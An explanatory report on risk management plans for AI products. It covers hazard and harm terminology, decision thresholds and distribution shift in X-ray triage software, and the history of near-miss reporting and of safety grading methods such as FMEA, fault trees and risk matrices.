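# Risk management plans for AI systems: extreme situations, safety levels, roles, adverse events and near misses

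## What a risk management plan is for, and the terms it uses

In a risk management plan, a product's maker sets out, before anything goes wrong, which dangers to look for, how much risk to accept, who does the work, who makes the decisions, and how to handle reports of trouble once customers have the product. The practice developed around physical products such as machines and medical devices, and now extends to products that use artificial intelligence, such as software that reads scans, predicts infections or steers cars. A plan for an AI product describes the extreme situations in which the software may fail, meaning rare or severe conditions at or beyond the limits of its design and testing. It gives each function a safety level, a grade that determines how strict the safeguards and evidence must be. It also names a risk owner for every risk, who is accountable for it and has the authority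 to act, and sets out how staff will record injuries and close calls.

In medicine, the manufacturer writes the risk management plan. Under ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international standard known as ISO 14971, the manufacturer is whoever is responsible for designing or making the device and offers it under their own name, even if a contractor builds it. In the EU AI Act, the "provider" has roughly the same role, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is a deployer. If it modifies the software on its own initiative and offers the result under its own name, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified device and must write a plan for it.

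The plan is easy to confuse with the risk management file, which records the work the plan sets out. Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, describes the plan in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* as a roadmap for the work ahead. The file contains the plan, the report that closes development, and all the records in between, or pointers to them. For any hazard, a reader of the file should be able to trace how the maker analysed and judged the risk, what the maker did about it, and how much risk remained.

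The criteria for accepting risk are the most important part of a plan. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so each product's limit exists only where its manufacturer has written it down. Van Vroonhoven argues for setting the criteria early to keep them objective. A team that has already seen its test results and has a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that the results are good enough.

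### From hazard to harm

Suppose a hospital uses software that checks every chest X-ray for a collapsed lung and moves suspect images to the top of the radiologist's queue. One morning the software fails to flag a collapsed lung. The radiologist, who has come to rely on the queue, leaves the image until the afternoon. Treatment starts hours late and the patient suffers lasting injury.

Most of the terms for the links in this chain come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, usually cited as Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the software's capacity to miss a collapsed lung, which exists even when no patient has one. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard, as when a patient is waiting and the unflagged image has not yet been read. Harm is injury, or damage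 to property or the environment.

The software can harm a patient indirectly, without touching them. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which brings together representatives of the EU member states, lists delayed diagnosis and delayed treatment as examples of indirect harm in *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023). Hazardous situations can also arise while a device works as intended, as Salisbury (2021) points out in *Using Medical Device Standards for Design and Risk Management*. If the manufacturer has promised that the software will find 80% of collapsed lungs, the software can miss the other 20% and still meet its specification.

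Risk, in this vocabulary, combines two quantities: the probability that harm occurs, and its severity, meaning how bad the harm is. Probability is the harder one to estimate, because it depends on the whole chain. ISO/IEC break it into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. Some invented figures show how the parts multiply. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung and that the software misses one in five, or 400. Suppose the radiologist leaves a quarter of those unread for hours, which makes 100, and that the delay injures one patient in ten. The result is ten injuries per 100,000 images:

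0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Only one of the four factors is a property of the software, and the other three are properties of the hospital and its patients, so a manufacturer cannot work out the risk from laboratory tests alone.

Manufacturers often turn such estimates into ranks. In Salisbury's sample tables, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is "occasional" and scores 3 out of 5, while a life-threatening injury is "critical" and scores 5. Multiplying the two gives 15 out of a possible 25, and the manufacturer decides which scores are acceptable, borderline or unacceptable. The method is convenient but rather crude, because risks that few patients would consider equivalent can get the same score. A short-term injury that needs treatment (severity 3) and happens once in a hundred uses (probability 5) also scores 15. The score also depends on the denominator. Ten injuries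 per 100,000 images is 1 in 10,000, or "occasional", but the same injuries counted per patient with a collapsed lung are 1 in 200, which lies between "probable" and "frequent" on the same table. Van Vroonhoven notes that manufacturers may count per use, per procedure, per device, per hour or across a population, and warns that a risk chart alone does not provide criteria for acceptance.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. ISO/IEC rank safeguards in a fixed order of preference: changes to the design, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. For the X-ray software, a better model would be a design change, and an automatic alert for any image left unread for an hour would be a protective measure. A sentence in the manual telling radiologists not to trust the queue would come last, because people may not follow it. Some risk remains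 even after all three, so Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It treats the everyday sense of "safe", protected from every hazard, as a misunderstanding, and recommends writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

### Two meanings of risk

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, defines risk differently, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the guidelines concern risks that organisations face. ISO has a new edition at the committee-draft stage.

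| | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is | the combination of the probability and the severity of harm | the effect of uncertainty on objectives |
| What is at stake | people, property, the environment | whatever the organisation is trying to achieve |
| Can risk be positive? | No | Yes |
| Entries for the X-ray software | a missed collapsed lung delays treatment | the same miss, plus lawsuits, lost sales, late delivery, or higher demand than expected |

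The two definitions can lead to opposite actions. If the manufacturer of the X-ray software buys liability insurance, that reduces its exposure but not the patient's. If it withdraws a doubtful version from sale, the patient's risk falls, but the company becomes less likely to meet its revenue target. If a register mixes both kinds of entry, a manager can trade one against the other without anyone noticing.

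The broader definition covers harm to patients when an organisation makes their safety one of its objectives, as many do, but the organisation also chooses how much weight to give that harm. Under Guide 51, harm to patients counts whatever the organisation's objectives are. In *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, Steimers and Schneider (2022) adopt the Guide 51 definition for workplace safety, though they acknowledge that the broader one is often useful from society's point of view.

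European AI regulation follows Guide 51. The AI Act's definition of risk, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has nearly the same wording. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explained the reasoning in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief for the people drafting standards under the Act. The brief describes managing risks to an organisation's objectives and addressing risks to individuals as fundamentally different tasks, and observes that existing international AI standards tend to focus on the first. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC followed that advice in *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft they released for comment that May. The draft expressly excludes managing risks that organisations face. It also widens the older idea of harm to cover fundamental rights alongside health and safety. A maker will find it harder to grade the severity of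 an unfair refusal, for example, than that of a broken arm.

### Adverse events, near misses and hazards

Once the product is in use, the plan has to distinguish between adverse events, near misses and hazards. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence linked to the product's use, whether or not anyone has shown that the product caused it. Examples include the patient whose treatment came late and a patient who deteriorates overnight after an unflagged scan, when nobody can yet tell if an alert would have helped. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone or something stopped it. For example, the software misses the collapsed lung, but the radiographer who took the picture notices it and telephones the ward. A hazard can exist without any event. If the hospital learns, before using a new portable machine on any patient, that the software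 cannot read the machine's images, it has found a hazard.

The organisations that collect reports draw these distinctions differently. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM), which runs a register of events in emergency departments, uses "near miss" only for incidents that never reached the patient. It calls an event that reached the patient but did no discernible harm a "no-harm incident". *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and "AI hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly do so. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, uses "incident" for both harm and near harm, according to the comparison of definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Events involving the X-ray software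 would be classified as follows under each set of terms.

| What happened | Term in a plan | ACEM | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan waits for hours, patient suffers injury | adverse event | adverse event | incident | AI incident |
| Scan waits for hours, patient comes to no harm | near miss | no-harm incident | incident | AI hazard |
| Radiographer catches the miss at once | near miss | near miss | incident | AI hazard |
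| Hospital learns of the weakness before any use | hazard | reportable circumstance | probably outside the definition | AI hazard |

"Hazard" is the most misleading term here. To a safety engineer it means a source of harm, which may be present in a product for years. In the OECD scheme it also covers events that have already happened and, by luck, hurt nobody. A manufacturer that copies OECD-style records into the hazard list of an ISO 14971 file will count some hazards many times, once for each close call.

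Laws add their own distinctions. Sidhu and colleagues read the AI Act's "serious incident" as covering harm that has actually occurred, whereas according to MDCG, EU medical-device rules require a manufacturer to also ask what would have happened in less fortunate circumstances.

### What a trained model is, and why it resists specification

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as an instruction for an infusion pump to sound an alarm above a certain flow rate. A trained model gets its behaviour from examples instead. For the X-ray software, developers collect many thousands of images that radiologists have already labelled "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, without anyone writing down what a collapsed lung looks like.

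For each new image the model produces a score, say between 0 and 1. A score is no use to a queue, which needs a yes or a no, so somebody chooses a decision threshold and the software flags every image that scores above it. Lowering the threshold finds more real cases and raises more false alarms. With the same 100,000 imaginary X-rays, the exchange might look like this:

| Threshold | Collapsed lungs found (of 2,000) | Missed | False alarms (of 98,000) | Share of alarms that are real |
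|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 400 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1,900 | 100 | 19,600 | 9% |

The lower threshold would cut the ten injuries to two or three if nothing else changed, but something else probably would. With more than 21,000 images marked urgent, truly urgent ones wait behind false alarms, and a radiologist who finds nothing in ten alarms out of eleven may begin to ignore them. Training cannot determine the right threshold, because that depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it belongs in the plan along with the reasons for it.

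All these figures hold only for images like the ones the developers used. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, if the training images came from patients standing upright in the radiology department, and the hospital then connects the software to intensive care, where patients lie flat, the model may miss far more than one in five collapsed lungs. Escaped air collects in a different part of the chest when a patient lies down, so a collapsed lung looks different. A change in how common the condition is also counts as distribution shift. At a hospital where only 500 of 100,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, the same model at the 0.5 threshold would still find four cases in five, but the share of alarms that are real would drop from 25% to about 7%.

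Conventional testing doesn't work well here. A tester can check the pump just below, at and just above its limit, and have good grounds for trusting the values in between. X-rays don't vary along a single scale like this. Steimers and Schneider argue that such boundary tests are difficult for AI because the space of possible inputs is so large and complex, and that it is often impossible even to fully define the limits of the environment in which the system will work.

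One remedy is for the software to hand doubtful images to a person, using the distance between the score and the threshold as a measure of confidence. Steimers and Schneider recommend this kind of safe failure but warn that distance from the decision boundary is informative only where training examples were plentiful. Where there were few or none, the boundary's position is largely a matter of chance, so a model can give a score far from the threshold to an image unlike anything in its training data. They also suggest simpler models that people can inspect, but concede that these are often less accurate.

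The maker of a product built with machine learning cannot list in advance every input that will make it fail. A plan can state which patients, machines and settings the test evidence covers, who will check that the hospital is still working within them, and how often.

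## Near-miss reporting before AI, 1931 to the 2010s

Since nobody can list every failure of a product in advance, a risk management plan has to draw on what people notice once the product is in use. Serious accidents are too rare in most workplaces to teach much, so safety managers have studied near misses for almost a century. Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry, gave them a reason to do this in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), where he estimated that of every 330 accidents that could injure a worker, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury.

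Later safety managers drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them concluded that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion, but this is among the most disputed ideas in workplace safety. It would be convenient if true, because small events are common and easy to study.

### The data behind the triangle

Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's figures. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the original research without success, and a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book told Manuele that they had only the earlier editions to work from. The first three editions mention a "most interesting and absorbing study" of accidents without injury. The fourth, published 28 years after the first, refers to more than 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have injured nobody, but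 few firms recorded such accidents in the 1920s.

Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents. In 1931 he described them as all having the same cause. In the second edition they were "of the same kind", and by the third they also involved the same person. Manuele tests that last version with the example of a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. By Heinrich's ratio, the worker would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

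Heinrich's definition of "major injury" was also broader than most readers assume. It covered any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, while a minor injury was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. The ratio therefore contains no information about deaths. Manuele describes a safety director who thought that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year had confirmed the ratio, although all 31 cases were major injuries by Heinrich's definition.

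Frank Bird, a safety director at the Lukens Steel company, had far more data. According to a tribute by two colleagues, Germain and Clark (2007), Bird studied 90,000 incidents at Lukens between 1959 and 1965 and found 100 minor injuries and 500 cases of property damage for every disabling injury. Bird then moved to an insurer and analysed 1,753,498 accidents reported by 297 companies. This produced the best-known version of the triangle, with 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no visible harm for every serious injury. The figure of 600 had a weaker basis than the others because, according to Bird's textbook, it came from some 4,000 hours of confidential interviews about close calls rather than from the companies' accident reports.

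*Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) compares Bird's ratio with Heinrich's and two British ratios from the 1970s. The comparison below also includes the Lukens figures.

| Study | Most serious | Lesser injuries | Property damage | No injury or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 | 29 | not separated | 300 |
| Bird, Lukens Steel, 1959–65 | 1 | 100 | 500 | not given |
| Bird, 297 companies, 1969 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 600 |
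| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 | 19 | 175, together with near misses | – |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 | 53 | 80 | 400 |

The ratio varies even more between industries. British figures that Rebbitt reproduces show 48 events without injury for each reportable injury in food manufacturing, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Some of this seventyfold spread must come from differences in what people recorded, but the ratio varies too much to be used as a constant.

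The critics' main evidence is that small events and serious ones have not fallen together. Manuele cites American workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003, in which the number of claims under $2,000 fell about five times as steeply as the number above $50,000. A 2004 bulletin from DNV, which had bought Bird's training institute in 1991, similarly said that firms that manage small incidents well have fewer of them, while their rate of major accidents stays the same or rises slightly. Rebbitt reports that researchers have found injuries and deaths moving in opposite directions in construction. One suspected reason is that firms with low injury rates are leaving injuries out of their records. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* quotes James Howe, a former union safety official, as saying that some companies with award-winning injury rates later had catastrophes.

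### Shared causes without a fixed ratio

This dispute mixes two claims. The stronger claim is that serious accidents and small events occur in a fixed ratio, so that halving one halves the other. The evidence above counts heavily against it. That evidence has little bearing on the weaker claim, which is that some close calls have the same causes as disasters, so investigating a close call can reveal the cause in time to prevent a disaster.

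In *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) separated the two claims and tested the weak one directly. Wright sorted 240 incidents at one British railway company into three groups: those that caused death or injury, those that caused damage, and near misses. The causes of each were coded with a list of 21 factors. Only three factors differed significantly in frequency between the groups: training, procedures, and errors from lack of knowledge. Wright called this qualified support. The caution is justified because groups drawn from only 240 incidents can be too small to reveal real differences, and because the near misses came partly from voluntary reports, while many of the accidents had gone through formal inquiries. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, later found matching patterns of causes in Dutch data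 on trains that had passed a stop signal.

Minor and severe injuries do not always have the same causes. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, which Petersen and Roos completed, rejects the idea of common causes. According to Wright, it points out that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary injuries. A firm that studied only its temporary injuries would therefore learn very little about electrical hazards.

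The largest test of whether less severe events predict deaths comes from American mining. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.63, and each additional event without injury multiplied them by 1.08. Much of this was an effect of size, since larger mines have more incidents and more deaths. When they adjusted for hours worked and the other kinds of event, the figures dropped to 1.37 and 1.02, and ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths.

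So the near misses had some predictive value, but not much, even though they were not trivial events. American mines have to report an accident without injury only if it is on a list of dangerous occurrences, such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for more than half an hour. A count that included every stumble and dropped tool would probably have predicted even less.

A simple formula shows how the weak claim can be true while the strong one fails:

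accident rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss escalates.

Here "near miss" has to mean every dangerous event of a given kind, whatever its outcome. Suppose trains on a railway pass stop signals 200 times a year, and one in 1,000 of these events ends in a collision. The railway should expect 0.2 collisions a year, or one every five years. If it halves the number of these events and nothing else changes, it should expect one collision every ten years.

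The formula misleads when the events are a mixture. Suppose that 180 of the 200 trains stop within a few metres of the signal, where the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000, and the other 20 run on into a junction, where it is 1 in 100. The average is still about 1 in 1,000. Now a training course halves the short overruns and leaves the long ones alone. The annual total falls from 200 to 110, and a manager using the average would predict one collision every nine years. The true figure has barely moved:

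90 × 0.00001 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.2009 a year, still about one every five years.

It also misleads when the chance of escalation changes, for instance because a busier timetable puts more trains in the junction. That chance is also hard to estimate. If 300 trains in a row pass a signal without a collision, the true chance of a collision could still be as high as 1 in 100, since 300 passes without one would then happen about 5% of the time.

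### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. The crew had understood their approach clearance as permission to descend at once to an altitude that was safe only nearer the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. This is the most persuasive kind of case for the weak claim, because a single near miss had the same cause as the disaster and the people who knew about it had no way of passing it on to other airlines.

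The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. AOPA, the association of American aircraft owners and pilots, says the programme arose because the investigation of a 1974 airline crash had shown that information was poorly shared. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, because it fines pilots and suspends their licences. In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed that the space agency NASA, which has no such powers, would receive and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flight-training site Boldmethod.

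The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else who sees a safety problem may report it, whether or not it led to an incident. They write an account on a form and send it to NASA by post or online. The form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details so that an analyst can ask them questions.

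NASA screens each report first. It leaves the names attached when it passes information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, or information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. For every other report, NASA stamps the date on the identity strip, returns the strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Staff also delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline while they work on the reports.

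If a report describes an urgent danger, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts the FAA and others who can act on it. It also periodically publishes findings for the aviation community. NASA cannot order anyone to change a procedure or repair a runway light, so correcting the problem remains the FAA's job.

The protection from penalties is narrower than the word "immunity", which pilots often use for it, suggests. Suppose a pilot drifts off the assigned altitude, a controller notices, and the pilot files a report four days later. The FAA may not ask NASA for the report or use it as evidence, but it can act on what the controller saw. It may still find that the pilot broke the rules. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

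- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot lacks the necessary skill or qualifications;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Under the third condition, a pilot who has been spared a penalty this way cannot count on being spared again for five years, but can still report as often as they like. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own protections.

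People have long asked how much the waiver matters to the system's success, and the question is the subtitle of Eisenbraun's law article *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. AOPA says that pilots often file reports specifically to get the waiver. Confidentiality probably matters at least as much, because the waiver doesn't help a mechanic who has broken no rule but is afraid of annoying an employer. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

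This kind of protection reverses one of Heinrich's assumptions. Heinrich blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by workers, but his method allowed only one cause per accident. Manuele notes that when Pennsylvania let investigators record several causes in 1953, they found unsafe acts in 93% of non-fatal injuries and unsafe conditions in 92%. A worker who expects to be named as the sole cause will keep quiet, and the employer will not hear about the unsafe condition. International aviation rules now require no-blame investigation of near misses, whereas AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

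### Why voluntary reports do not give accident rates

The 1.5 million reports don't measure how safe flying is, because the number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and nobody knows that share. If 1,000 events occur in a year and people report 10% of them, the system receives 100 reports. If 500 events occur the next year and people report 40% of them, it receives 200 reports, twice as many, even though flying has become safer.

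The share of events reported also differs by type of event. Pilots who stray from an assigned altitude have a reason to report it, to protect their licences, so altitude errors will be over-represented compared with, say, confusing taxiway signs. Two pilots may each report the same event. Calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of flights on which the same thing could have happened, and the reports do not include one.

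Worse, organisations may receive fewer reports when they most need them. Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University, studied two decades of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), near misses were less likely to be reported when NASA's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when the agency put safety ahead of other goals. A manager who looked only at the totals could have mistaken a drop in reporting for an improvement in safety.

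### When people take luck for safety

People can report a near miss only if they recognise it as one. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people do this by asking students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and a near miss, but significantly different ratings after a failure. They judged the manager on the outcome, including the part due to luck.

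A second set of experiments looked at how near misses affect people's later decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that people with the near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so their choice can't simply be explained as learning from experience that the danger was smaller.

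Even if this counts as learning, a run of harmless events is often weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If one event in twenty ends in disaster, the chance that ten in a row end harmlessly is still about 60% (0.95^10).

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied how people respond to near misses, using scenarios that included hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took fewer precautions afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. A report form can apply this finding by asking what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed, and by placing the answer where the reviewer will see it.

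These experiments were done on paper, with no participant's own ship or spacecraft at stake, so they do not show how large the effect is in a real control room. They are still a reason not to assume that staff who see a close call will be alarmed by it.

### Hospitals copy the forms

Around 2000, hospitals in several countries began to build reporting systems, usually modeled on aviation's. Researchers could then compare the reports with an independent record of what happened to the same patients, which is hard to do in aviation.

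*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents in an NHS hospital* (Sari, Sheldon and colleagues, 2007) compared the case notes of 1,006 admissions to a large English hospital with the hospital's incident reports. The two sources together contained 324 incidents, of which the reporting system had captured 54, or 17%. It did worse on incidents that harmed the patient. The notes showed that 110 admissions had at least one such incident, and the reporting system had picked up six of those. The study covered only one hospital, and case notes are incomplete too, since 21 of the 54 reported incidents did not appear in them.

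American results were similar. The inspector general of the US health department reported in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospitals' reporting systems contained about 14% of the events in which care had harmed a sample of Medicare patients. The inspector general had identified these events from patient records and then asked the hospitals whether their systems contained them. Staff had usually not thought of the missing events as something to report, often because they looked like ordinary complications. This was a more common reason than fear of punishment. The hospitals made few changes in policy or practice in response to the events that staff did report.

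Carl Macrae, who had studied incident reporting in airlines, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied the wrong part of the airlines' approach. Hospitals collected huge numbers of reports and treated the totals as a measure of safety, or of how open their staff were, but put far less effort into investigating them. In aviation, a report is supposed to start an inquiry by people with the expertise to understand the problem and the standing to get it fixed. A hospital with only two people to read thousands of reports of minor falls is likely to miss an important one.

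Defenders of reporting have a good reply to the figures on missing reports, which is that the systems exist for learning, not counting. Macrae largely agrees, and the history of flight 514 supports the point, since a single report might have been enough to prevent the crash if it had reached the right people. On this view, it matters little that a hospital captures 17% of its incidents, and even less that healthcare has no fixed ratio, as Taxis and colleagues found in a study cited by Yorio and Moore.

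The reply has two limits. First, a small sample is good enough for learning only if it includes every important kind of event, and the American study suggests that whole categories are missing because staff never see them as incidents. Hospitals have to look for those events themselves, for example by reviewing a random selection of case notes each month. Similarly, close calls with software that reads scans can expose a failing model before it injures anyone, but only if somebody recognises them. Second, the hospital has to act on what it learns. If it files the report and doesn't change the procedure, the next patient faces the same hazard, and the nurse who wrote the report has less reason to write another.

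## How safety levels were defined for machines and software, 1949 to 2011

A product's maker has to decide how much care each part needs before the product is in use, when there are no near-miss reports to draw on. Between 1949 and 2011, engineers in the weapons, process, car and medical-device industries developed methods for making this decision. In most of them, engineers list what could go wrong, rate how bad each problem would be and how likely it is, and assign a grade that determines how much design work, testing and outside checking the maker must do.

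### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military described failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in a 1949 procedure called MIL-P-1629. An engineer goes through a product component by component and asks how each one could fail, what would then happen to the whole product, and what to do about it. The original procedure sorted failures by the seriousness of their effects. Car makers later popularised a numerical version, in which a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies the ratings:

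score = severity × occurrence × detection.

Occurrence is how often the failure arises. The detection scale runs backwards, so that 1 means the maker's checks will almost certainly catch the problem and 10 means they almost certainly won't. The team then works on the highest scores first. Two invented entries for an infusion pump show what can go wrong:

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
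|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sticks open | fatal overdose | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Keypad stops responding | treatment starts late | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

A team that followed the scores would repair the keypad before the valve. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, attributes this problem to multiplying ratings that are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of three ranks has no definite meaning. The severity scale also ranks annoyances, lost functions and safety failures together.

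Krisper also objects that good detection lowers the score without making the hazard less severe. This is only partly fair, because a defect that an inspector catches in the factory never reaches a patient. But multiplication lets good detection offset any severity, including death. Many teams therefore require action on every failure of severity 9 or 10, whatever its score. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the multiplied score with a look-up table that puts severity first.

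### Fault trees

FMEA examines failures one at a time, but many accidents require two or more failures. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the fault tree in the early 1960s, while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins failures that must all happen.

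Suppose the pump overdoses a patient only if it runs too fast and its alarm fails. It runs too fast if the software calculates the wrong rate (1 infusion in 10,000) or the valve sticks open (3 in 10,000). The alarm fails 1 time in 100.

- OR gate: 0.0001 + 0.0003 = 0.0004. The exact figure is very slightly lower, because both failures could occur in the same infusion.
- AND gate: 0.0004 × 0.01 = 0.000004, or 4 overdoses per million infusions.

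The AND gate lowers the estimated risk of an overdose by a factor of 100, but the multiplication is valid only if the alarm fails independently of the pump. If the same software calculates the rate and triggers the alarm, and an error in the calculation always silences the alarm, then every such error leads to an overdose. The total becomes 0.0001 + 0.0003 × 0.01 = 0.000103, about 26 times the first estimate.

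Separate pieces of software may not fail independently either. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

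### The risk matrix

Fault trees need failure rates, which a team often lacks early in a project. A risk matrix needs only categories. The American defence department's safety standard made the idea familiar, and its 1977 edition, *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), already had separate sections on the severity and the probability of hazards. Krisper reproduces an example from a later edition, MIL-STD-882C:

| | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
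|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | medium | high | high | high | high |
| Critical | low | medium | high | high | high |
| Marginal | low | low | medium | medium | high |
| Negligible | low | low | low | low | medium |

In American defence projects, the category determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk. *MIL-STD-882C* separately lists ways to reduce the risk in an order of preference much like the one in Guide 51, with procedures and training last.

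The matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks are arguably "frequent", but the first machine gets a medium rating because a one-ounce spill is "negligible", while the second gets a high rating because a ten-pound spill is at least "marginal".

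### Cox's proof and the defence of matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that better drafting cannot entirely remove such errors. Its argument starts from the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell should be larger than every risk in a green cell. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument step by step.

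In a risk matrix with severity on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, risk can be defined as their product. Points with equal risk lie on a curve that slopes downwards, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across them. If a red cell and a green cell share a border, a curve through the middle of that border passes through both cells. Some green points then lie just above the curve and some red points just below it, so some green risks are larger than some red ones. To avoid this, red and green cells cannot share an edge, and the matrix needs at least one colour in between.

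Red cells cannot appear in the bottom row or the left-hand column either. Those cells include probabilities or severities close to zero, and hence risks as small as any in the green corner. Cox then adds two more conditions. A small increase in both probability and severity must not jump straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows, at least for red and green. Only one three-colour matrix with three rows and three columns meets all these conditions:

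| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | green | yellow | red |
| Medium probability | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low probability | green | green | green |

Many safety engineers would refuse to use this matrix because it colours a catastrophe green whenever its probability falls in the lowest band. The defence department's matrix rates the same cell "medium". The proof is valid, but it assumes that colours should depend on probability times severity and that the lowest band extends to zero. A designer who wants rare catastrophes to get extra attention has a good reason to reject the first assumption, but can then no longer claim that the colours rank risks by expected harm.

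Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose severity rises as their frequency falls, which is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. In one example, a two-by-two matrix divides both axes at 0.5, and the hazards follow the rule frequency = 0.75 − severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and risk 0.09, the product of the two, and is rated medium. One with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35 and risk 0.14, but is rated low. The matrix ranks these hazards worse than chance would, because every low-rated hazard carries more risk than every medium-rated one, apart from ties at the boundaries.

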